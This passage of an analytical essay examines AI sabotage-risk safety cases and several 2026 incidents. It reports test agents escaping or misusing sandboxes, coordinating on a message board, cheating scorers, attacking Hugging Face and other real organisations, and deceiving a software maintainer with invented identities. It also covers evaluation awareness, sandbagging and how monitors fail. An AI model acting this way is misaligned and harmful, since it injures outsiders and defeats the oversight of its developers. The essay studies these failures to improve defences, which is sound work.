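9. distorting decisions within major governments.

The three claims about Opus 4 are strongly reassuring about pathways that need long, careful, undetected work, such as keeping an unauthorised copy running, but less so about pathways that a single action could complete. Anthropic was least able to rule out leaks, though it also thought they were the furthest from directly causing a catastrophe.

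Anthropic's 2026 list has eight pathways and no longer includes leaks, most likely because leaks are only remotely connected to catastrophe. If so, their removal is not evidence that a model wouldn't attempt one. The reason should appear next to the new list, because readers who see only the list might assume that Anthropic had found a way to rule leaks out.

The pilot report also excluded any threat in which deliberate harm by people plays a central part. This makes the analysis manageable, and Anthropic assesses some kinds of human misuse elsewhere. But the sabotage argument and the argument about weapon-makers would not cover an employee who secretly instructed a model to spoil safety research. They also would not cover the case Shah and colleagues imagined, in which a misaligned model recruits a malicious person.

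### The first reviews

Two groups reviewed the pilot. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review for Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, which looks for flaws in the company's safety arguments. METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, wrote the external one, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Bowman says METR had no financial relationship with Anthropic. METR saw the unredacted report and could request information from many parts of the company. Both groups disagreed with some details or framing but accepted that the risk was very low.

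Anthropic's training had put some pressure on Opus 4 to write innocent-looking reasoning, which makes the reasoning weaker evidence. Staff had misunderstood one another about this until METR asked, and that question may have been METR's most useful contribution. Anthropic disclosed the problem and said it had moved away from the practice in newer models, partly because of METR's work. It also edited the report in response to both reviews, mainly to describe the existing situation more clearly rather than to add safeguards.

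The pilot report was out of date in one respect before it was published. During the external review, Anthropic saw warning signs of evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and said that the report's argument did not cover either model.

### From inability towards intent

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, ordered the argument differently. It began with reasons to expect the model to behave well, including experience with earlier models, the incentives in training, and researchers' difficulty in deliberately producing models that are coherently or subtly misaligned. It then described the alignment assessment, in which Anthropic found no dangerous, coherent goals. The report now used the model's unreliability mainly as a reason to believe that the model could not undermine the assessment. Anthropic used the same structure in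 its wider risk report that month.

This changed the role of inability in the argument. In the pilot, Anthropic used inability as evidence that the model could not carry out sabotage. In February, it used inability mainly to show that tests of the model's intentions were trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues had predicted in 2024 that developers would shift from arguing inability towards arguing trustworthiness as models improved, and Anthropic did so within about four months of the pilot.

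METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it found several of the supporting claims weak. METR mainly disagreed about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that a model may recognise tests. The review relied partly on the fact that Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is good evidence against frequent, visible misbehaviour but much weaker evidence against sabotage, because a model that quietly weakened a research project would not cause a noticeable incident.

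Anthropic revised the report and sent METR a new version on 3 March. METR also reviewed that version and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match it (METR, 2026).

In April Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) revised the argument again for Claude Mythos Preview. It looked closely at how the company had trained the model, including whether training might have taught the model to look good on the assessment. It also split the ability to deceive into narrower skills, such as reasoning without leaving a readable trace, keeping secrets, and acting carefully and decisively. The split is an improvement because a model may be good at one skill and poor at another, and testers can measure each separately.

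Anthropic now rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also disclosed its own errors, which it thought posed no significant danger with this model but reflected a standard of rigour too low for more capable ones. Its analysis did not cover honest mistakes by the model or intentional misuse by people. Leaving out honest mistakes is understandable in an analysis of misalignment, but it is hard to decide what counts as one. If a model attacks a real computer because it has wrongly concluded that the computer is part of a test, one assessor could call that an honest mistake and another could call it reckless. Anyone who relies on the exclusion needs to know whether it covers such cases.

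Outside critics objected to different parts of the April argument. One complaint was that Anthropic seemed to promise too much about future models when it suggested that it could see an achievable way to keep the risk down. Anthropic replied that it had meant only the failures already found in Mythos Preview, and changed the wording to make this clear.

Anthropic concluded that the model had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk, reasoning that its assessment would probably have detected a coherently misaligned model. In a post, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, argued that the assessment was not critical, because models at this level already seemed unlikely to cause a catastrophe before anyone assessed them. If that is right, Anthropic's conclusion was probably correct, but the tests added little support for it. Anthropic would then have much less evidence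 to rely on once it built a model that did not seem safe in advance.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objected to a comparison between the model and a seasoned mountain guide, whose clients choose to take on dangerous climbs. It compared people instead to passengers on an aircraft with AI as the engine. This criticism concerns who bears the risk and whether they agreed to it. It affects how low the estimated likelihood of sabotage should be before a company leaves out a defence on other people's behalf, but not the estimate itself.

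### How Anthropic divided the risk in August 2026

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering risks as of 15 July. The sabotage section, renamed "Misalignment in high-stakes settings", deals mainly with Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, which Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. The Next Web reports that the company has no plans to release Model 2. Withholding a model reduces the risk of sabotage less than the risk of misuse, because a model used only inside Anthropic still has the access that most of the sabotage pathways need.

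Anthropic made eight numbered claims. It separated misalignment that arises by itself from misalignment that somebody engineers, and harm through the eight listed pathways from harm through any other pathway. For the listed pathways, it also distinguished misalignment it already knew about from severe misalignment it might have missed. The missed misalignment could be pervasive (present in most situations) or context-dependent (present only in particular ones). The risk from each type is roughly the product of the chance that the misalignment exists, the harm it would do if nobody intervened, and the chance that Anthropic would fail to prevent that harm.

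| Source of risk | How likely or harmful it is without mitigation | Whether Anthropic would prevent catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Known misalignment | It exists, but the expected harm is low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown pervasive misalignment | Very unlikely to exist (Claim 3) | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown context-dependent misalignment | Expected harm is low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |
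| Pathways not on the list | Low, because the list is sufficient (Claim 7) | No separate claim |
| Engineered misalignment | Low (Claim 8) | No separate claim |

The table shows where Anthropic relies on intent. If a model were misaligned in most situations, Anthropic would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. If that means a two-in-three chance, mitigation would cut the risk to a third, and any further reduction would depend on the claim that no such model exists. Anthropic makes no separate claim that the harm from such a model would be small.

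### Why the other claims depend on covert capability

Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them secretly undermine Anthropic's checks. It is missing from the table because it supports most of the other claims. Much of the remaining argument has the form "we looked for this kind of misalignment and did not find it", which is reassuring only if the model could not have hidden it.

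Anthropic supports the "very unlikely" in Claim 3 with four weaker statements. Experience with earlier models makes pervasive misalignment unlikely, and so does the alignment assessment. Experiments in deliberately training misaligned models and the particular training of these models each make it somewhat unlikely. Together these can justify a stronger conclusion if they are independent, but they may not be if the model has strong covert capabilities. Such a model might have misled both the people who monitored its training and those who ran the assessment, and its predecessors might have done the same.

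Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being misaligned (all figures here are invented) and then passes four checks. An aligned model would always pass, while a misaligned one would pass each check one time in three. If the checks are independent, the chance of misalignment falls to about 0.3%. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that a misaligned model is deceptive enough to pass all four. The chance of misalignment then falls only to about 2.7%, nearly nine times the 0.3% figure.

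A misaligned model might fail a test of deception on purpose. Kumari reports that Anthropic pointed out that a model might also do badly because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly. Testing an honest model could therefore lead Anthropic to underestimate what a dishonest model with the same abilities could do. The argument needs separate estimates of intent and capability, but the two are hard to tell apart in such tests.

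Anthropic acknowledges much of this. The first limitation it lists is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes. It adds that abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it thinks, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Stronger covert capabilities or more common evaluation awareness would weaken several of the claims at once, so a risk estimate that treated each claim's uncertainty separately would be too low.

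### Known misbehaviour and repeated attempts

Claim 2 concerns bad behaviour that Anthropic has already seen. The company argued that its models were not misaligned beyond trying too hard to complete their tasks, and that it had seen no sign of covert misalignment. It made an exception for deliberately poor work, which is inherently hard to detect. In a separate assessment of incidents during cyber tests, Anthropic similarly called its models' actions misaligned but narrow in scope. "Narrow" describes the models' aims, and a model can still cause extensive damage while pursuing a narrow aim.

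The argument for Claim 4, on context-dependent misalignment, is largely the same as for Claim 3, but Anthropic is less confident in it because testers are less likely to come across behaviour that appears only in unusual situations. Anthropic also retains part of the pilot's inability argument, saying that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe through any of the pathways and that current models are not capable enough.

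Claim 5 also assumes that a misaligned model would make several attempts at harm that Anthropic could still reverse, many of them where monitoring would record them, so the company expects to catch at least one and respond. If monitoring catches half of all attempts, the chance of catching at least one is 99.9% over ten independent attempts, but only 50% for a single attempt. The argument is sound for a model that misbehaves whenever a particular situation arises, but much weaker for one that waits for a single good opportunity, and the pilot was already less reassuring about harm from single actions. Anthropic treats irreversible harm separately, and expects it to come mainly from a model that copies itself out of the company or keeps an unauthorised copy running inside it.

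### Whether eight pathways are enough

In Claim 7 Anthropic argues that its list of pathways is sufficient, largely on the grounds that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and these were the routes it found. Bowman gave a similar account of the pilot, saying that Anthropic kept refining the list until it felt reasonably confident that ruling out the nine pathways would rule out sabotage more broadly.

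A developer probably could not offer stronger evidence, since it cannot list pathways that nobody has thought of. But Anthropic had recently found that it had overlooked its human-feedback contractors when assessing weapons risk, so it could reasonably allow for missing pathways in its overall rating.

A separate group could test the claim by drawing up its own list without seeing Anthropic's. If the group produced the same eight routes, that would be some evidence that Anthropic's list is complete. A list with only five of the eight and three new ones would cast serious doubt on Claim 7.

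### Who would want to engineer a misaligned model

Claim 8 covers people, or other AI models, that deliberately make a model misaligned, for instance by training it to behave badly when its input contains a secret trigger. This brings back part of what the pilot had excluded. Anthropic considers the risk low because such a flaw would be difficult to insert and get past the company's checks. It also argues that few people would want to cause a catastrophe, since people mostly act in their own interest.

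The argument about difficulty is stronger, because a developer can test it by asking staff to plant a flaw and seeing whether colleagues find it. The argument about motive covers too few people. Very few people would want a catastrophe for its own sake, but a rival company, a government or an ambitious insider might want a powerful model to be secretly loyal to them because it would serve their interests. They might cause a catastrophe without intending one, because a model trained to deceive its developer on one person's behalf could go on to deceive for other reasons.

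Self-interest is also a poor guide to what an AI model would do. A misaligned model that helped train its successor might try to pass on its own aims, a risk Anthropic partly covers under tampering with code and training data. For human adversaries, Claim 8 would be more convincing if Anthropic named the groups that might want a disloyal model and explained what would stop each of them, much as it already does for people who might want a biological weapon.

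### From "very low" to "low"

The Next Web reports that Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. The change may have come before August, since Anthropic wrote in its June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that alignment risk "remains" low. Anthropic added that making Fable 5 generally available had opened new pathways to harm.

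Several developments probably contributed. The models had become more capable, which made it harder to argue that they could not carry out or conceal sabotage. Anthropic thought they might recognise tests more often than its measurements showed, and might understand its monitoring better than it realised. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July had also made Anthropic less confident that severe misalignment appears only when someone trains for it. All of these weaken the evidence that the risk is small, even though Anthropic did not report finding a model with catastrophic aims.

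The ratings are hard to use because they have no numbers attached. The pilot report said in 2025 that the pathways were too poorly understood for agreement on a precise probability. Suppose "very low" means 1 in 10,000 a year, "low" means 1 in 1,000, and the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. A defence that removed 1% of the risk would then be worth $10 million a year under the old rating and $100 million under the new one. Even a rough range would help readers judge which defences Anthropic can still justify leaving out.

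### Reviews of the August argument

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Zvi later wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, on the thezvi blog, that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

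Anthropic could have redacted any part of this review or vetoed its publication. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to small changes that did not affect the conclusions. The terms still matter, because a company with a veto could suppress a damning review and leave outsiders thinking nobody had written one. Jurkovic and colleagues expect different terms in future, since Anthropic has announced greater access for independent evaluators.

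METR had more access when it reviewed another part of the report, on the risk that AI will automate AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This affects the sabotage argument indirectly, because a model that does more of a company's research has more opportunities to sabotage it. Anthropic now counts Claude as leading 26% of its AI development tasks, according to a list of criticisms that Zvi reproduces.

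thezvi gave Anthropic credit for disclosing alarming things that it could have kept quiet, but noted that its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, had not requested an external review of the report.

Anthropic also included a review by Claude. Asking a model to check the case for trusting models is a small example of the deference arguments that Clymer and colleagues describe, and it has the same weakness. A misaligned Claude would have reason to approve the argument, so its approval is weak evidence that the argument is sound. Claude's objections are more useful, because people can check a specific objection without trusting Claude.

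### Means, motive and opportunity at four companies

Anthropic's reports cover only its own models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. METR called it a pilot and published it in May. The report focused on rogue deployments, in which agents run without their developer's knowledge or permission. This risk roughly corresponds to the seventh pathway in Anthropic's original list.

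According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), an online summary of the findings, METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means (capability), motive (intent) and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments. METR could not confidently rule out any of the three.

According to the summary, METR analysed 44 documented incidents of misalignment. Agents cheated in 16% of their successes on hard tasks. They scored about 72% on a test of subversion, compared with about 90% for human experts. Monitors caught more than 80% of bad behaviour, but the scenarios were artificial.

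Given the cheating figure, an agent's motive for starting a rogue deployment could simply be to finish its task. An agent that breaks rules for that reason might also start an unauthorised copy of itself if the copy would help. A developer could be right that its agents have no hidden long-term goals and still be wrong to assume that they would never start a rogue deployment.

METR's conclusion is compatible with its agreement, in the same spring, that sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because a minimal rogue deployment is far less serious than a catastrophe. The developer might find it within hours, or it might end without doing any harm. But Anthropic's rating must then depend partly on what would happen after an agent started such a deployment, not only on the agent being unlikely to try.

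METR's assessment of rogue deployments left out a large category of risk, agents that undermine human control indirectly. An agent might, for instance, give its developers subtly bad advice about safety without ever running where it should not. Anthropic's pathways on safety research address some of this risk for its own models. For the other three companies, the assessment does not show whether their agents would undermine control in this way, or whether anyone would notice.

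## Test agents in 2026 that attacked systems they were expected to leave alone

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each found that AI agents in their cybersecurity tests had attacked real organisations or people. To measure how well the models could attack computers, the testers had switched off some of the safeguards in ordinary customers' versions. They were then relying on the beliefs that the sandbox was closed, so an agent had no opportunity to harm outsiders, and that an agent would not try to harm outsiders even if it could reach them.

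Press reports tend to conflate agents breaking out of a sandbox with agents using a connection left open by mistake. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that Anthropic's models "broke out" of an isolated test environment. But Anthropic reported that the environment had an internet connection nobody knew about, and that no model deliberately tried to escape. A developer whose agents broke out needs a stronger sandbox, while one that left a connection open needs someone to check the existing sandbox.

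### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had tested its sandbox and trusted it. The agents had no direct internet access, but many needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that fetched packages.

In its technical report, OpenAI lists the risks it designed these controls to address. The list includes unauthorised internet traffic, so somebody had considered that an agent might try to get out, but it does not include agents working together. OpenAI describes the controls as a balance between security and usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time, but does not say who judged that balance acceptable or when.

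The main missing defence was monitoring. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already used automated monitors to read the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these tests.

On 8 May, two months before the attack, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to break into the package service to get them, and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this at about that time.

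On 27 June, staff followed a security alert to a test whose agents were using the service to exchange messages and explore the network. The staff on call advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The leaders who handled the outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its significance.

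The next day, agents found new flaws and got back onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, copied four private code repositories, and obtained credentials and some internal data. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

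Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked it whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own systems, where agents had gained control of a research cluster, prompted a wider investigation. The following day OpenAI found evidence that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face too.

So OpenAI's belief that the sandbox was closed had been wrong since May, and people at the company had seen evidence of this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of them could have triggered an earlier response. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* adds that the company regards the breach as much as a failure of alignment as of security.

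OpenAI shut down the model responsible for most of the attack, locked away its weights and removed the package service from its research sandboxes. It now requires monitors to read a model's reasoning whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or tests, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two involved in the attack. It is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task seems impossible.

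### Anthropic's models and three outside organisations

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own past tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the search found six runs out of 141,006 (about 1 in 23,500) in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into a real organisation's systems. The rate may be higher among runs that had an open internet connection, since it is unclear how many did.

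Anthropic told Claude in each prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic believed this, but it was untrue because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. Either company could have found the mistake by testing the connections beforehand or watching the logs during the runs. Putting the unchecked assumption in the prompts made matters worse, because Claude relied on it too.

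The three models involved behaved differently. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the model's fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real but continued the attack.

During a test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real computers in about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model then entered that company's systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then concluded that the internet was fake, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. When outside computers began installing the package, it treated this as part of the exercise. Israeli analysts similarly dismissed Egypt's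 war preparations in 1973 as an exercise.

The third model, an unreleased research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the company as real and stopped without being told to. Anthropic suggests that more advanced models may respond better, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

The earliest incident happened in April, so the errors went unnoticed for about three months. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed either. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day it found the first worrying records. It has since promised to monitor test records more widely and to check its suppliers more rigorously.

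Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. That seems fair for the model that stopped. It is less convincing for Opus 4.7, because the model's mistaken belief about the sandbox cannot fully explain what it did after it recognised a real company.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose, so it knew the sandbox was open. The agents' actions tested only its belief about how they would behave.

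AISI gave the agents open internet access because it wanted to see what a capable human attacker could achieve with these models, and because the agents needed to download tools. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier generations of models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. It had not told the agents to avoid attacking or deceiving people online, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. AISI had therefore left out defences based on an outdated assumption about the models' intent.

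AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It also did not restrict which parts of the internet the agents could use, although it already had detailed network restrictions in all its other kinds of evaluation.

AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. Across ten of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the maintainer into approving the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Another agent posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

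Nine of the ten runs used Mythos 5, and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol. That is about one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and one of the 35 GPT-5.6 Sol runs, but the runs were not independent. Some agents built on what others had left, and most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. The other five models took no such actions in 44 runs, which by the rule of three is still compatible with a rate of nearly 7%.

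On 28 July, three days after the first unauthorised actions, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it admits that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases. A maintainer stopped the malicious code by reviewing and rejecting it.

AISI is now adding live monitoring and finer controls on network access, and it will require testers to justify giving an agent any internet access. It also plans to check that tasks are solvable. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going beyond its task. Such mistakes do not fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in some runs with adequate instructions.

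### OpenAI's training run of 20 September

OpenAI had another breach two months after it began tightening its sandboxes. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools.

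Asking a chatbot for help is much less serious than breaking into a company, but the agent still reached an outside service that OpenAI had meant to block. OpenAI had already worked on this problem over the summer.

| Case | Was the sandbox closed? | What the agents did outside it | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | OpenAI thought so, but agents broke through | Broke into Hugging Face and copied private code and data | Monitoring of reasoning, stronger isolation, training to stop safely |
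| Anthropic, April to July | Anthropic thought so, but it had an open connection | Broke into three organisations | More monitoring, stricter checks on suppliers |
| AISI, July | No, AISI allowed internet access | Tried to plant malicious code and deceive people | Live monitoring, limits on internet access |
| OpenAI, September | OpenAI had a filter, but an agent got past it | Questioned a chatbot | Pause in tool-using work with its most capable models |

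### How each belief excused neglect of the other

Testers who are sure that a sandbox is closed have little reason to ask how an agent would treat outsiders. Anthropic's prompts, for example, did not limit where Claude could look for its target, which would have been harmless in a sealed simulation. Testers also have little reason to restrict an agent's access if they are sure it is well behaved, and AISI let its agents use the whole internet.

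The chance that an agent harms an outsider on a given run is the chance that it can reach one multiplied by the chance that it would then attack. If a tester estimates each at 1 in 1,000, the product is one in a million, and neither estimate seems worth checking. If nobody checks and each chance is really 1 in 10, the risk is 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times the tester's figure.

Multiplying the chance that a sandbox has an opening by the chance that an agent uses it also assumes that the two are independent. That was roughly true at Anthropic, where a human mistake had left the connection open regardless of what the model was like. At OpenAI, the agents that forced the sandbox open were those most determined to complete their tasks, so the openings appeared where agents were most likely to use them. Wijk and colleagues found that more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board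 during the attack joined in. The agents' cooperation weakened the sandbox further, because hundreds of them could use an opening that one had found.

Runs without an attack can also mislead a tester who believes both that the sandbox is sealed and that the agent would not attack outsiders. If the sandbox is sealed, even thousands of such runs provide no evidence about what the agent would do if it could reach outsiders. They also provide little evidence that the sandbox is sealed if the agent usually has no reason to look beyond its task. More than 140,000 of the runs that Anthropic reviewed involved no break-in, and a tester could easily have taken that as support for both beliefs.

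The same confusion may affect how organisations learn from each other. AISI's agents began their unauthorised actions on 25 July, four days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The announcement was directly relevant to AISI's test because it was evidence about how agents behave when they are stuck. But someone who thought it was only about a broken sandbox might reasonably have considered it irrelevant to a test with open internet access.

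### What the agents wanted

Neither the outside investigators nor the three organisations reported a model hostile to the people it attacked. AISI concluded that its agents acted to complete their assigned challenge. Anthropic saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

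The OpenAI agents had a very narrow motive. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software to obtain a hidden code. Of these tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

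Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden codes by cheating. But they had read that the scorer might reject a code obtained in the wrong way, so they looked for details of how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find those details. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how a code was obtained, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

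Although their aim was narrow, transcripts read by Wijk and colleagues show that agents realised the attack was out of bounds and unethical. They joined anyway because it seemed useful and because they were inclined to help each other. Fortune had suggested in July, before the transcripts were read, that the agents might not even have considered their work cheating. A few agents refused to take part. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another posted "GO", which it took as permission.

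This evidence about motive is fairly good but limited. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and six days at OpenAI. They could not read everything, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the material, although it had carried out about 5% of the activity. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. AISI is less sure about its own case because it cannot yet tell when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

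A threat model based only on whom an agent might want to harm would have missed these attacks. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they thought it held something useful for their test, not out of hostility. To anticipate such attacks, a developer has to ask what an agent stuck on its task might want and who has it. The answer may differ for every task, so a fixed list of likely victims is not much use.

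A developer also cannot rule out attacks on third parties just because tests find that a model has no secret, lasting goals, even if the tests are right. The developer needs evidence of how the model behaves when its task is impossible and a third party seems to have the answer.

A narrow motive is reassuring in some ways. The agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and most of their deception was aimed at the automatic scorer, so a monitor that reads their reasoning has a good chance of catching them. Developers can also remove much of the incentive by fixing impossible tasks and rewarding agents that give up.

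However, the agents' aims sometimes broadened. OpenAI found that some stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials for the group. Others gave up their own chances of success to gather information for it. OpenAI also found that attempts to get round restrictions had become more common during one of the training runs that produced the main model, partly because training had rewarded them. So the model's intentions were changing while OpenAI relied on them. The independent investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so this remains unknown.

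### Whether normal safeguards would have caught it

All three organisations say they had deliberately switched off some safeguards. According to Out-Law, AISI's technical report lists this as one of five possible contributing factors. OpenAI and Anthropic also argue that the safeguards on their public products would have detected or blocked the behaviour.

Anthropic makes the claim without reporting a test of it, while OpenAI gives some evidence. In preliminary experiments, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the same instructions and software as the versions customers use. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record OpenAI tested. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging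 Face.

A hundredfold reduction may not be enough. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 50,000, the 700 that joined the attack were 1 in 71. A hundredfold reduction would leave about 1 in 7,100, which is more than three times the rate of 1 in 25,000 that would justify omitting the second network barrier in the earlier example. This comparison is rough, because many agents joined only after others had shown them how, and stopping the first few might have kept the rest from joining.

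The claim about monitors is also weaker than it sounds. OpenAI improved its monitoring methods using what it had learned from the attack, so it is unsurprising that they work well on records of that attack. A fairer test would use misbehaviour that the monitors' designers had not seen.

Some public safeguards would have prevented the incident by blocking the test itself. OpenAI's filters are supposed to stop dangerous cybersecurity requests from reaching its models, and an ExploitGym task is such a request. But blocking the test doesn't show what would happen if a customer gave an agent an innocent task and the agent decided to attack something. The agent that tried to break into the package service in May had a similarly innocent task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet.

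Outside checking of these claims has been limited. OpenAI (2026) hired the security company CrowdStrike to help confirm what the agents had done in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's networks. But Wijk and colleagues had agreed with OpenAI not to assess its safeguards, and did not see OpenAI's report before publication. Anthropic and AISI were each discussing an independent review with METR when they disclosed their incidents.

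Even a perfect monitor is useful only if someone acts on its warnings. OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June, traced it to the right test, saw that the agents were exchanging messages, and let the test continue. Under the company's new rules, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

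## Keeping an exclusion under review

The UK AI Security Institute judged that its agents could have open internet access. That may well have been right for earlier, weaker models, but nobody was required to review the judgement when the models improved. An organisation that omits a defence because an attempt is unlikely should record, when it approves the omission, what would change its decision and who must then act.

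### A record for the second barrier

The second network barrier from the earlier example would cost $200,000 a month. At 10,000 runs a month, it is worth building if agents try to break out in more than 1 in 25,000 runs. Suppose the model has passed the clean test and the internal check described earlier, which together put the chance of an attempt at about 1 in 94,000 per run. The developer leaves the barrier out and files this record.

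| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Agents using this model, with their present tools and access, try to break out in fewer than 1 in 25,000 runs |
| Evidence | 3,000 test runs without an attempt and an internal check that raised no flag. The estimate also assumes a 1% starting chance that the model is harmful and a 50% chance that a harmful model would hide it |
| Owner | The head of agent testing, by name, who can stop the runs and pay for the barrier |
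| Signs of failure | Any attempt, blocked or not; a new model; wider access; more than 31,000 runs a month; monitors missing some runs |
| Expiry | Six months after approval |
| Fallback | Pause the runs within an hour of an attempt, and keep them paused until the barrier is in place, which takes two months |
| Reviewer | A named security engineer from another team, who did not write the safety case and can refuse to renew the exclusion |

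The assumption includes a number so that it can be disproved, since nobody could disprove a claim as vague as "our agents are well behaved". The evidence includes the two guesses because the estimate depends on them as much as on the tests.

Six months is long enough for a fair test, because if the true rate were exactly 1 in 25,000, the 60,000 runs in that time would have a 91% chance of producing at least one attempt. The exclusion should lapse on the expiry date unless the reviewer renews it, unlike Britain's Ten Year Rule, which stayed in force until somebody overturned it.

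Keeping the record up to date also costs money. On the developer's estimate, the barrier would prevent about $53,000 of expected harm a month, so leaving it out saves a net amount of about $147,000 a month. If the extra monitoring and review needed to support the exclusion cost more than that, the developer should build the barrier.

### Four events that should reopen the decision

If runs rise to 100,000 a month and the barrier's cost stays the same, the break-even likelihood falls to 1 in 250,000. The estimate of 1 in 94,000 stops justifying the omission at about 37,600 runs a month. If runs are growing by 10% a month and the barrier takes two months to build, the review has to start at about 31,000 runs a month, which is why that figure appears in the record.

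Evidence that one model is unlikely to behave in a certain way does not carry over to its successor. OpenAI found that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their sandbox, but a newer one often kept trying and looked for ways to act outside the sandbox. A developer who had counted thousands of clean runs with the earlier models would have learned little about the newer one. A model that has been trained further should also count as new, since attempts to get round restrictions became more common during one of OpenAI's training runs.

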